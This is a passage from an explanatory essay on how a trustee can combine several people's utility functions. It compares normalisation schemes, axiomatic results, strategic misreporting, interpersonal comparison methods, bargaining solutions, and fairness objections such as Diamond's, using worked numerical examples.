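*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) includes Arrow's criticism and avoids the problem by taking each person's best and worst outcomes only from the Pareto frontier. The scale then depends only on options that a trustee might have a reason to choose. F isn't one of them, so adding it doesn't change the scale.

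Gonczarowski and Segev use this scale to measure an outcome's loss, which is the highest available average of the parties' scaled utilities minus the outcome's own average. The loss is 0 for B, 0.025 for A and C, and 0.225 for D. The sizes of these losses are meaningful, as well as their order. D's loss is nine times A's, so A is exactly as good as a lottery with a 1/9 chance of D and an 8/9 chance of B.

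Six axioms determine this measure completely, apart from a single unit for all cases. Four of them are fairly mild:

- An outcome that everyone finds at least as good as another has no greater loss, and it has a smaller loss if someone prefers it.
- The order in which the people are listed doesn't matter.
- The loss of a lottery is the average loss of its outcomes.
- Some option in every case has a loss of 0.

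The fifth concerns groups of different sizes. If several copies of a group face the same choice separately, the difference in loss between two options is the same for all the copies together as for one group.

The remaining axiom is a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, removing outcomes must not change the differences in loss between those that remain, provided that each person's best outcome and her worst outcome on the frontier are as good for her as before. If the axiom instead refers to her worst outcome overall, whether or not it is on the frontier, the same kind of proof leads to relative utilitarianism. So the choice between the two scales depends on which worst outcome we think is relevant.

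A measure of this kind lets us compare different problems. Gonczarowski and Segev apply it to random serial dictatorship, a common way of allocating things like housing or school places without money. People take turns in a random order, each choosing their favourite remaining object. The procedure can be wasteful, but its average loss per person is never more than 0.693. Any other procedure that uses only people's rankings of the objects has a worst-case loss of at least 0.5 − 1/n, where n is the number of people. So no such procedure can reduce the worst case over all problems by more than about 28%.

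The scale requires only the worst object each person can get in an efficient allocation. Gonczarowski and Segev show how to find this object quickly, even though it is computationally intractable in general to determine whether an efficient allocation can give a particular person a particular object.

Another method that ignores dominated outcomes comes from a reader's comment under the LessWrong post *Combining individual preference utility functions*. Each party's scale is the gap between their best outcome and what they would get on average if a randomly drawn party made the decision. Ann would pick A and Bob would pick C, so Ann's average is 5 and her scale is 10 − 5 = 5. Bob's scale is 50.

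The commenter admits that the result can jump. Suppose another outcome is worth 5 to Ann and 99.9 to Bob. As a dictator, Bob would still pick C, so w stays at 10. If he comes to value the new outcome at 100, it ties with C. The method breaks such ties in Ann's favour when it calculates her scale, so her scale falls to 2.5 and w doubles to 20. The method also favours majorities. If a second person with Ann's preferences joins, each one's weight relative to Bob is 20 instead of 10, so together they count four times as much as Ann did alone.

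The frontier scale can also jump when an outcome is added. The new outcome might be worth −10 to Ann, as F is, and 101 to Bob. It gives Bob only 1 more than C does and Ann 10 less, but no other outcome dominates it, so it counts toward the scale. Ann's range doubles, w falls to about 5, and the trustee chooses C.

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* distinguishes individual normalisations, which set a party's scale from that party's function alone, from collective ones, which use everyone's. The frontier and random dictator scales are collective, because Ann's scale depends on what the others want. If Dan joins and F is his favourite outcome, F is no longer dominated. Ann's weight relative to Bob's then falls from 10 to 5 on the frontier scale, although neither Ann's nor Bob's utility function has changed.

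### Axioms for relative utilitarianism

Economists have argued for the ordinary range because it doesn't have that drawback. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived relative utilitarianism from axioms in 1999. To deal with dominated outcomes, they assumed that the list of outcomes includes everyone's best and worst possibilities. If F was on the list from the start, nobody can change the weights by adding it later. But Ann's dread of F then permanently reduces her influence on every other choice, however unlikely F is.

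Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They start with an exchange rate that an observer could work out from a planner's choices. Suppose the planner can shift one percentage point of probability from Ann's worst outcome to her best. The exchange rate is the number of points that the planner would shift from Bob's best outcome to his worst in order to do this. For the trustee, the rate is w/10, so if w is 20, he would take two points from Bob to give Ann one. Under relative utilitarianism, the rate is always 1. Börgers and Choo assume Independent Prospects to ensure that the rate exists for every pair of people. They also assume that the planner satisfies the expected utility axioms and Strong Pareto, and they add three axioms.

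The first is separability, which requires the exchange rate between two people to depend only on those two people's preferences. This excludes a planner who protects minorities by giving more weight to anyone whose preferences are unusual. If there is a third person, Dan, separability implies that each person's weight depends only on her own preferences. The rate between Ann and Bob equals the rate between Ann and Dan divided by the rate between Bob and Dan. If we hold Dan's preferences fixed, the rate between Ann and Dan depends only on Ann's preferences, and the rate between Bob and Dan only on Bob's.

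The next condition, invariance, concerns redundant outcomes. An outcome is redundant if some lottery over the other outcomes is exactly as good for everyone. The exchange rates must stay the same if people change their minds only about which lottery that is. The range satisfies this condition because a redundant outcome can't be better than a person's best other outcome or worse than her worst.

Variance doesn't satisfy it. Suppose there is a fifth outcome that Ann and Bob both consider exactly as good as A. With all five outcomes equally likely, w is 10.8 and the trustee chooses B. If Ann and Bob instead consider the fifth outcome exactly as good as B, w rises to 11.5 and the trustee chooses A, even though their preferences among the original four outcomes are the same.

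Invariance also excludes a paternalistic planner who gives less weight to people with bad taste. If there are enough outcomes, we can turn one set of preferences into another by changing only redundant outcomes at each step. A person's weight stays the same at every step, so it can't depend on what she wants. The last axiom, anonymity, requires the planner to treat people alike, which makes the weights equal.

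The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people. It also leaves out some lists of preferences, such as those in which two people want exactly the same things, although any list it omits is very close to one it covers. Börgers and Choo left open whether a natural set of axioms works for every list. Instead of separability, Dhillon and Mertens use a weak condition called monotonicity and a technical continuity condition. Without continuity, their other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many people share her preferences.

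Börgers and Choo present their axioms as a possible description of a planner's behaviour and show what that behaviour would reveal. They don't claim that a planner ought to follow the axioms. Someone who thinks minorities need extra protection can reject separability without making a factual mistake.

### The menu or every possible outcome

Anyone who uses the range still has to decide which outcomes to include. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Philipp Peitler and Karl Schlag derive two versions of relative utilitarianism by relaxing Arrow's conditions in different ways. They assume that the planner's ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, Strong Pareto and anonymity. No rule can do this and also satisfy both of these conditions:

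- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of the outcomes on the menu ignores what people think of outcomes that aren't on it.
- Menu independence: removing some outcomes from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the rest.

Peitler and Schlag relax one condition at a time, using the idea of a comparable outcome. An outcome is comparable to a set of others if each person finds it as good as some lottery over that set. Unlike with redundant outcomes, the lottery can differ from person to person. D is comparable to A, B and C, because Ann finds it as good as B and Bob finds it as good as A. Adding or removing comparable outcomes never changes how good anyone's best or worst outcome is.

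Suppose independence of irrelevant alternatives applies in full, but menu independence applies only to the removal of comparable outcomes. Then the planner must scale each person's utility from 0 to 1 over the menu. If instead menu independence applies in full, but independence of irrelevant alternatives applies only to comparable outcomes outside the menu, the planner must scale each person's utility from 0 to 1 over every possible outcome. Both proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes for n people.

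The two scales can lead to very different choices. Peitler and Schlag take an example from Pearce, in which someone has to choose between options x and y for five kindergarten children. Under x, the first four children get 1,001 toys each, and the fifth dies a long and terrifying death from an illness. Under y, the first four get 1,000 toys each, and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x.

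To put these preferences into perspective, Peitler and Schlag add four outcomes that aren't on the menu. In each of them, one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. The first four children would risk only a tiny chance of death for one more toy, so on a scale that includes their own deaths, y is almost as good for them as x. If it is worth 0.999 to every child, the totals are:

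| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Scale set over x and y only | 4 | 1 |
| Scale set over every possible outcome | 4 | 4.995 |

When the menu has only two options, scaling each function over it amounts to a majority vote, so the fifth child dies. The frontier scale gives the same result if x and y are the only outcomes, because neither dominates the other.

Peitler and Schlag also apply their approach to a monopolist that sells to students and adults. Students pay $20 and adults pay $35 if it can charge them different prices, but everyone pays $30 if it has to set a single price. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they paid.

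| | Students | Adults | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus, different prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
| Surplus, single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |
| Scaled, different prices | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Scaled, single price | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

In the scaled rows, 0 means a group is priced out of the market and 1 means it pays only the production cost, which is zero here. The surplus is higher with a single price. On the scale that covers all possible prices, charging different prices is better if the two groups are the same size, and a single price is better only if students make up less than about 29% of buyers. On a scale that covers only these two policies, the better policy is the one the larger group prefers.

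Peitler and Schlag recommend the scale over all possible outcomes for public policy, partly because a policymaker often faces a series of yes-or-no decisions that should be consistent with one another. They recommend the menu scale for bargaining, where they think a fair share depends on what the parties could achieve together. They also warn that a planner who is free to tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

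### Exaggeration

So far the trustee has known Ann's and Bob's true utility functions. If he has to ask for them and adds the raw numbers, Ann and Bob can each gain by multiplying their own numbers by a thousand. As Aziz points out, normalising prevents this. But Ann and Bob can still misreport the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

In the case with F, the trustee uses the range and chooses C if both are honest. Suppose Ann claims that F is no worse for her than C. Her reported range is then 10 instead of 20, w is 10, and the trustee chooses B, which gives her 6 instead of 0. By hiding how much she dreads F, she exaggerates how bad C is relative to her other outcomes.

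To see which lies help in general, suppose Ann doesn't know what anyone else will report. She thinks the four outcomes are otherwise equally likely to win, and that reporting an outcome above her average raises its chance of winning in proportion to how far above it is. Her expected gain is then proportional to the covariance between her report and her true function, which is the average product of their deviations from their means.

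With the range, she gets the highest covariance by reporting 1 for every outcome she likes more than average and 0 for the rest. For Ann, that means reporting 0 for C and 1 for everything else. With equal variance, this report has a drawback, because pushing values to the extremes raises the variance and the trustee then divides her numbers by a larger number.

| Ann's report | Covariance, with the range | Covariance, with equal variance |
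|---|---|---|
| honest | 1.275 | 3.57 |
| 0 for C, 1 for A, B and D | 1.375 | 3.18 |

When the variance is fixed, Ann can do no better than report her preferences honestly, because two functions with given variances have the highest covariance when one is a positive affine transformation of the other. This is the best argument that variance scaling curbs exaggeration.

The argument requires the parties to share the probabilities that the trustee uses to calculate the variance, and each outcome to be in contention to the extent those probabilities imply. Real parties often know more. If the trustee uses the standard deviation and everyone is honest, he chooses A and Bob gets 0. But if Bob knows Ann's numbers, he can see that B is a close second and report it as 60 instead of 45. This raises his standard deviation only from 41.1 to 42.4, so the trustee chooses B and Bob gets 45.

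The gap from average to best is easier to exploit. Bob can block A by pretending to be happy with every other option. He keeps A at 0 and reports 100 for B and C and 90 for D. This raises his average, so his scale falls from 63.75 to 27.5, and the trustee chooses B instead of A.

Changing the measure won't solve the problem completely because, according to Armstrong, every normalisation that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship can reward lying. A trustee might still reasonably accept some exaggeration if he thinks the rule leads to better choices when people are honest.

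### A judgement about fairness

Armstrong, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tried to find a principled normalisation for individual functions, and Armstrong writes that the attempt failed "in a certain sense". We should expect this if a normalisation is a judgement about fairness, because each measure makes the parties equal in a different respect. Normalising by range gives them the same gap between best and worst, and normalising by variance gives them the same spread. Normalising by the gap from average to best gives them the same gain from getting their way instead of leaving the outcome to chance. A trustee can use the axioms to see what he commits to by preferring one kind of equality to another, but not to decide which kind the parties deserve.

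None of these measures shows how much the outcomes matter to the parties. Suppose two friends want Harsanyi's Mozart ticket. One adores Mozart, the other would find the evening mildly pleasant, and each cares only about whether he gets the ticket himself. On the range scale, getting the ticket is worth 1 to each friend and not getting it is worth 0, so giving it to either friend produces the same total. The two choices also tie on every other scale in this section, because the two functions are mirror images. A tie is sensible if the friends have equal claims and Harsanyi wants to be fair, but it doesn't show which of them would enjoy the concert more.

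## What further information would settle the weights?

With n parties, n − 1 suitable trade-off judgements settle all the weights, so one is enough for Ann and Bob. If the trustee is indifferent between A and B, the 4 units that Ann gains from A must matter as much as the 45 that Bob loses. Then 4w = 45, so w = 11.25.

In a larger group, the judgements have to link everyone. If the trustee compares Ann with Bob and Bob with Dan, he has also fixed how Ann compares with Dan. Comparing Ann with Bob a second time wouldn't set Dan's weight, but it might expose a mistake. For example, if the trustee is indifferent between A and B, and also between B and C, w would have to be both 11.25 and 9.17, so he has to revise one of those judgements.

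If the trustee picks B, we learn only that w is between 9.17 and 11.25. He can be more precise by asking himself what chance of B, with D otherwise, would be as good as A for certain. Ann gets 10 from A and 6 from this lottery, so she loses 4. Bob gets nothing from A and 45 times the chance of B from the lottery. If the trustee settles on a chance of 8/9, then 4w = 40, so w is 10 and he should choose B. If he settles on 4/5, then 4w = 36, so w is 9 and he should choose C.

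Health economists use a similar method, the person trade-off, in which they ask how many people would have to receive one benefit to match a given number receiving another. Suppose the trustee thinks that moving ten people like Ann from D to A is worth as much as moving nine people like Bob from D to B. Then 10 × 4w = 9 × 45, and w is about 10.1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who describe the method, object that it assumes that benefits to different people add up. That would matter to someone still deciding whether to add, but the trustee has already accepted a weighted sum.

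Judgements like these partly answer Wei Dai's worry that the trustee must make the decision before he can find the weights. He can derive weights from simple cases in which he has a firm view, then use them in complicated ones.

The trustee can do all of this without knowing how strongly Ann and Bob feel. Harsanyi compared this to the way a rational person acts as if he had assigned probabilities to rival hypotheses, even when he has little evidence. Likewise, a trustee who satisfies the theorem's premises acts as if he had compared Ann's gains with Bob's. But a trustee who doesn't yet have a view on how their gains compare needs something to base one on.

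### Imagining oneself in another's place

Harsanyi proposed that the trustee imagine having an equal chance of becoming Ann or Bob, with that person's circumstances, tastes and other traits. The best outcome is the one he would choose without knowing which of them he would become. To choose, this impartial observer needs extended preferences, which compare being one person in one outcome with being another person in another. For example, he has to decide whether he would rather be Ann with A or Bob with C.

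The observer's extended preferences must satisfy the expected utility axioms and what Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Principle of Acceptance, which says that when the observer compares two prospects for Ann, he prefers whichever she prefers, and likewise for Bob. His utilities for being Ann and for being Bob are therefore positive affine transformations of U1 and U2 respectively. Since he has an equal chance of being either, he maximises the average of the two, which is a weighted sum of U1 and U2 plus a constant.

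The equal chance makes Ann and Bob equally important. The relative size of their units depends on where the observer places each person's best and worst outcomes on his own scale. Three observers might do this as follows:

| | First observer | Second observer | Third observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| being Ann with C | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| being Ann with A | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| being Bob with A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
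| being Bob with C | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| w | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Choice | C | B | A |

For the first observer, Ann's 10 units span 40 points, or 4 points per unit, and Bob's 100 units span 50 points, or 0.5 points per unit, so w is 4 / 0.5 = 8. The observer would rather be Bob at his worst than Ann at hers, but this doesn't affect the weights, which depend only on the gaps.

All three observers accept all of Ann's and Bob's preferences but make different choices. Harsanyi thought such disagreements come from ignorance. He believed that people's preferences have causes, such as biology and upbringing, and that anyone subject to the same causes would react the same way. If so, observers who knew enough about Ann and Bob would agree about what it is like to be each of them.

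It is hard to see how knowing what caused people's preferences could settle the weights. An observer who fully imagines being Ann ends up with Ann's preferences, which compare only the things that could happen to Ann. To compare her life with Bob's, the observer needs a point of view that belongs to neither of them, and knowing what caused their preferences doesn't supply one.

The method still works well when the difference is large. Almost anyone who imagined being each of Harsanyi's two friends would conclude that going to the Mozart concert makes more difference to the one who adores Mozart, whereas the normalisations in the previous section could only produce a tie. But Ann and Bob are a close case, and observers whose estimates of Ann's range differ by a fifth may choose different outcomes.

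### A common unit

If Ann and Bob could both measure their gains against the same thing, we could compare those gains without imagining being either of them. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines comparability this way. The simplest case is money. Suppose each person's utility is the amount of money they have plus some value for everything else. An extra £1 then raises anyone's utility by 1, so a utility difference of 5 is worth £5 to each person.

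Caradonna and Raines replace money with a "virtual commodity", a rule for changing any state of affairs into one with t more units of an abstract good. Adding 0 units must change nothing, and adding 2 units and then 3 must have the same effect as adding 5. The commodity is a unit for someone's utility function if adding t units always raises that person's utility by exactly t. Several functions are comparable if one commodity is a unit for all of them.

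When people are choosing between lotteries, the good can be a shift of probability. Ann and Bob both prefer any lottery between A and B to D, so the trustee can define one unit as a fixed shift of probability from D to such a lottery. He then scales each function so that the shift is worth 1 to both people, which makes w equal to Bob's original gain divided by Ann's. For a complete shift from D, the gains are:

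| Lottery that replaces D | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | w | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% A, 60% B | 1.6 | 27 | 16.9 | A |
| 53% A, 47% B | 2.12 | 21.15 | 9.98 | B |
| 60% A, 40% B | 2.4 | 18 | 7.5 | C |

The trustee can produce any positive w by changing the chance of A. So every set of positive weights for Ann and Bob corresponds to some common unit, and requiring a common unit doesn't narrow the choice of weights.

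Caradonna and Raines show that several known rules differ only in the unit they use. They consider lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prize. If the unit is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, adding the utilities gives relative utilitarianism. Using other shifts that everyone welcomes as the unit gives other weighted sums of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem.

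A third unit multiplies the probability of every prize except the worst by the same factor. The utilities that fit this unit are logarithms of expected utility, scaled so that the worst prize has utility 0, and adding them gives a product rule like W. If people's preferences are varied enough, the only other common units combine such a multiplication with a shift. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing among the valid units requires further economic or moral considerations.

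Their definition excludes some popular measures. In one example, a planner must choose which of two goods to tax. Either tax would raise the same revenue from three households. One household has twice the income of the others and spends 80% of it on the first good. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the income it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. By this measure, the total loss is about 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, so the second tax looks better.

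But those three income measures have no common unit. If the planner instead uses an equal proportional increase in everything a household consumes as the unit, the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, and the first tax is better. The income measure gives the rich household the most weight, while the proportional unit treats a 1% loss as equally bad for all three. Someone who thinks a 1% loss hurts a poor household more would reject the proportional unit too, even though it passes the test.

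### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested using the smallest change in pleasure a person can notice as a unit of measurement. The economists Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa have more recently revived the idea. If every just-noticeable step counts equally, whoever feels it, we can set the weights by counting each person's steps.

Suppose Ann can distinguish 30 steps between C and A, and Bob can distinguish 30 steps between his worst and best outcomes. A step is then a third of a unit for Ann and 3.33 units for Bob, so w is 10 and the trustee chooses B. If Ann could distinguish 36 steps, w would be 12 and the trustee would choose A.

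So this unit favours sensitive people. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, it implies that a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same rise in income. That may be right if she enjoys the money more. But she may only be better at telling similar feelings apart, just as a trained taster can distinguish wines that others can't without enjoying the wine any more than they do.

Counting steps may also give different utilities from people's choices between lotteries. Ann's choices put B 60% of the way from C to A, but B might be only 15 of her 30 steps above C. The trustee could use the total number of steps to set her scale and still use her choices to place the options in between. He would then treat steps as equal when comparing Ann with Bob but as unequal when considering Ann alone.

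Measuring hormone levels or neuron firing would avoid relying on what people notice, but it would require assuming that the same physical change always makes the same difference to someone's well-being.

### What people think of one another's gains

The trustee can ask the people themselves instead of looking for a unit. Anyone who gives up something for another person, or gives to one charity instead of another, has already compared two people's gains. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, derives weights from such comparisons.

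Mori splits each person's preferences into two parts, one about what happens to that person and one about what happens to others. The merged function adds up only the first parts. If two lotteries differ only in what Ann gets, the function ranks them by Ann's preference, whatever the others want for her. People's preferences about others affect only the weights.

Suppose the trustee also asks Dan, who isn't affected by the choice. Ann thinks one unit for her is worth 40 for Bob, Bob thinks it is worth 2.5, and Dan thinks it is worth 10. Mori's rule takes the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. Here the product is 1,000, so w is 10 and the trustee chooses B. If Ann restated her utilities in other units, all three answers and w would change by the same factor, so the choice would be the same.

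The ordinary average would not work, because its result depends on which way the trustee asks the question. The average of 40, 2.5 and 10 is 17.5, which leads to A. If he had instead asked how many of Ann's units are worth one of Bob's, the answers would have been 0.025, 0.4 and 0.1. Their average is 0.175, which makes w about 5.7 and leads to C. The geometric mean gives the same result whichever way he asks.

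For three or more people, Mori shows that three axioms single out this rule:

- When a choice affects only some people, the merged preference depends only on how everyone values outcomes for those people.
- If everyone has the same preferences, the merged function has them too.
- It makes no difference which person holds which preferences.

The result requires everyone to care at least a little about everyone else, and to agree with each person about what is good for that person. The first requirement is essential because if one person gave Bob no weight, the product would be zero, and so would Bob's weight in the merged function.

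The rule can also rule out a plan that everyone supports. Suppose Ann now gives all three people equal weight, while Bob and Dan each give Ann as much weight as themselves but give each other only an eighth as much. The geometric means are then 1 for Ann and 1/2 each for Bob and Dan. Under one plan, Ann loses 1.05 units and Bob and Dan gain 1 each. Ann supports it because she counts their gains as fully as her own loss, for a total of 1 + 1 − 1.05 = 0.95. Bob and Dan support it because each also counts an eighth of the other's gain, for a total of 1 + 0.125 − 1.05 = 0.075. But the merged function gives the plan a negative total, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.05 = −0.05. So the trustee who uses this rule respects unanimity only about what people want for themselves.

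Mori warns that the weights will reflect people's prejudices. If Dan looked down on people like Ann and thought that a unit for her was worth only as much as a unit for Bob, w would fall from 10 to 4.6 and the trustee would choose C. People with many friends or a large family may also get more weight. Mori suggests that courts or a constitution could protect those whom others undervalue.

Selfishness has a similar effect. If Ann cared an eighth as much about Bob as before, she would value one unit for herself as much as 320 for him. Then w would double to 20 and the trustee would choose A. A person could therefore gain influence by caring less about the others, or by pretending to.

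### What happens without an agreement

Bargaining theory uses what each party would get if they failed to agree, called the disagreement point, rather than a judgment of how much anyone's gains matter. Measuring each party's gains from that point gives the utilities a meaningful zero.

If d1 and d2 are Ann's and Bob's utilities without an agreement, the Nash solution is the lottery that maximises

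(U1 − d1) × (U2 − d2)

among those that leave neither of them worse off than no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives both of them the same fraction of the largest gain they could hope for, and makes that fraction as large as possible. For two disagreement points, the solutions are:

| Without an agreement | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| both get 0 | 10/11 B, 1/11 C | 20/23 B, 3/23 C | 9.17 |
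| they get D | half A, half B | half A, half B | 11.25 |

In the first row, the Nash solution gives Ann 5.45 and Bob 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 5.22 and 52.2, which is 52% of the best possible result for each. Both solutions are lotteries on the straight segment between B and C, so they imply the same weight. In the second row, both solutions give Ann 8 and Bob 22.5. Ann gets 6 if the talks fail, so Bob has to offer her more.

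The second row assumes that Bob's best possible result is 45, since any option better for him would leave Ann with less than 6. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) instead defines the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution using each party's best result among all the options. Bob's best result is then C, and the solution becomes a 9/29 chance of A and a 20/29 chance of B. So bargaining also raises the question of which outcomes should set a party's scale.

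For the Nash solution, w is always Bob's gain divided by Ann's, which is 50/5.45 in the first row and 22.5/2 in the second. So the less a party gains from the agreement, the more each unit of that party's utility counts.

#### Why these solutions?

Both solutions satisfy four conditions that Treutlein lists: nobody ends up worse off than without an agreement, no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off, changing the units or zero point of anyone's utility function doesn't affect the outcome, and swapping the parties' names doesn't affect it either. The Nash solution also satisfies a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options other than the chosen one doesn't change the choice.

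Suppose D is the disagreement point. We can measure gains from D in units that make A worth 1 to Ann and B worth 1 to Bob. The line through A and B then contains all the points where the two gains add up to 1, and no available option lies above it. Suppose also that every point on or below this line were available, within some large limit that is the same for both. Swapping Ann and Bob would leave this set unchanged, so their gains must be equal. Since the agreement can't be wasteful, each must gain 1/2. An even lottery between A and B gives them those gains and is actually available, so removing the imaginary options doesn't change the choice.

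For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies a different fifth condition. If new options raise one party's best possible result without changing the other's, the first party must not end up with less. Its defenders consider it fairer because people with better prospects get more. Treutlein replies that dividing gains equally makes sense only when something like money is worth the same to everyone.

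Without the condition about names, each party's gain in the Nash product can have its own exponent, so there are free parameters again. If both get 0 without an agreement, and Ann's exponent is 2 while Bob's is 1, the solution changes to a 1/6 chance of A and a 5/6 chance of B, and w rises from 9.17 to 11.25.

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash solution is the same as the rule W, so its weights depend on the menu. The weights of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution do too. If C is removed, Bob's best possible result falls from 100 to 45. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then chooses A with probability 2/7 and B with probability 5/7, so Ann's expected utility rises from 5.22 to 7.14 and the implied w from 9.17 to 11.25.

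#### Should power set the weights?

The main argument for using a disagreement point is that people who can walk away won't accept a deal that makes them worse off, and normalising can select such a deal. In an example from Treutlein, two players both get 0 if each acts in their own interest, but equalising the variance of their utilities selects an outcome worth −1 to one and 3 to the other. Ann, too, could end up worse off. If she and Bob get D without an agreement, scaling their functions so that each has the same sum of values leads to C, which gives her 0 instead of 6, so she would refuse to take part.

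The Nash solution is also what negotiators would agree on under some conditions. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the parties take turns making offers, and the talks may break down after each refusal. As the chance of a breakdown shrinks towards zero, rational parties' agreement approaches the Nash solution. A trustee who uses the Nash solution can tell Ann and Bob that they would have reached much the same deal without him.

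But someone can have a strong bargaining position without having a strong claim. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* imagined two people who have to choose a raffle ticket together, with exotic animals as the prizes. One ticket would give them gains of 0.025 and 0.24 over not buying, and the other 0.005 and 0.86. The first ticket has the larger product of gains, so it is the Nash choice if they don't randomise. The person who hardly cares whether they buy a ticket therefore gets the one he prefers. He would lose this advantage if a new ticket offered a good chance of an ibis, which he desperately wants.

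A commenter objected to settling moral questions by bargaining. If everybody dies when the parties fail to agree, the person who minds this least has the strongest bargaining position, and it is hard to believe that anyone deserves more weight for that reason.

A further problem is that weights that depend on what happens if the parties disagree give people a reason to make threats. Suppose Ann and Bob will get D if they don't agree, so Ann expects 8 from the Nash solution. If Bob can credibly threaten to destroy D and leave them both with 0, his expected utility rises from 22.5 to 50 and Ann's falls to 5.45, which is less than the 6 she would have had if they had never negotiated. Treutlein shows that this can happen whenever the parties choose their disagreement actions to strengthen their positions.

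The trustee could ignore threats and define the disagreement point as what the parties would get if each pursued their own interests. But with three or more parties, two that cooperate may harm a third. Treutlein finds that sometimes, as a result, no agreement can both make everyone better off than at the disagreement point and prevent any group from gaining by leaving.

Whether power should count at all depends on whom the trustee is acting for. If Ann and Bob are business partners who can dissolve their firm, one of them may leave rather than accept a merged function that ignores their alternatives. If they are young children in his care, the fact that one child would suffer more without him is no reason to give that child less. If the parties are one person's conflicting values, they cannot separate, so there may be no natural disagreement point.

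## Does a weighted sum leave out fairness or strength of feeling?

Even a trustee who is satisfied with his weights may suspect that the sum leaves out fairness or strength of feeling. It counts how much each person can expect to get, but not whether everyone had a fair chance. It also relies on utility functions that come from choices between lotteries, and those choices may reflect how Ann and Bob feel about risk as well as how much they care about the outcomes.

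### One ticket and two equal claims

The economist Diamond raised the objection about fairness in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's paper. In his case, two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. For example, Harsanyi might have a spare concert ticket and two friends, Gail and Hugh, who would enjoy the concert equally. Going is worth 1 to each and staying at home 0. With equal weights, the sum is 1 whether Harsanyi gives the ticket to Gail, gives it to Hugh, or tosses a coin for it. But many people think he should toss the coin, because giving the ticket to Gail leaves Hugh no chance of going.

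This preference conflicts with independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. Since the claims are equal, giving the ticket to Hugh is exactly as good as giving it to Gail. By independence, we can replace "Hugh gets it" with "Gail gets it" on one side of the coin without making the toss better or worse. But then Gail gets the ticket whichever way the coin lands, so the toss is exactly as good as giving it to her. Unequal weights don't justify the toss either, because giving the ticket to the friend with the larger weight is then better.

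Fair chances are different from equal results. Suppose another coin toss sends both friends to the concert on heads and neither on tails. The table includes the two product rules from earlier. W multiplies the friends' expected utilities, while V multiplies their utilities in each outcome and then averages the products.

| | Heads (Gail, Hugh) | Tails (Gail, Hugh) | Sum | W | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
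| Gail gets the ticket | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss for the ticket | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both go or neither goes | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Someone who cares about fair chances ranks the second row above the first, as W does, and gives up independence. Ranking the third row above the second, as V does, reflects a concern for equal results and violates Pareto indifference, because Gail and Hugh are each indifferent between those two rows. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject unanimity about lotteries.

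A sum can still favour equal shares of a divisible good. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, giving two people five cakes each produces a total of 4.47, while giving all ten to one person produces 3.16. The fairness objection is strongest when the good is indivisible or each extra unit is worth as much as the last.

### Which chances count?

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the axioms apply to social decisions just as they apply to individual ones. He also thought that giving artificial randomising a moral role would lead to very strange policies.

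It is hard to decide which chances count. Suppose Gail asked for the ticket before Hugh by pure luck, and yesterday each had an even chance of asking first. If an even chance is enough for fairness, Harsanyi can now give Gail the ticket without tossing a coin. By the same reasoning, nobody could complain about being born poor, since luck decided that too. Diamond's supporters can answer that only some chances count, such as those that the person in charge deliberately gives to people with equal claims. But then fairness depends on how Harsanyi treats his friends, which the probabilities alone don't describe.

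Someone who accepts this can keep independence by describing the outcomes more fully. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, defines a social state so that it includes the fairness of the procedure. A function of Harsanyi's kind then escapes Diamond's criticism and reflects the ideas of fairness that the members of society hold. For example, staying at home might be worth 0 to Hugh if Harsanyi gives Gail the ticket without a toss, but 0.2 if Hugh loses a fair toss. If Gail feels the same way, their utilities add up to 1.2 with the toss and 1 without it. Independence still holds because "Gail is handed the ticket" and "Gail wins the ticket in a fair toss" are now different outcomes.

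If Gail and Hugh don't care about the procedure, the trustee can treat fairness as a party with its own utility function, as he could with promise-keeping. Either way, he has to limit how finely he describes outcomes. Someone with the Allais preferences could also say that getting nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain, and treat it as a separate outcome. If every difference in circumstances counts, no pattern of choices can violate the independence axiom. So the trustee needs a reason for counting a difference, and Hugh's complaint that he had no chance seems a good one.

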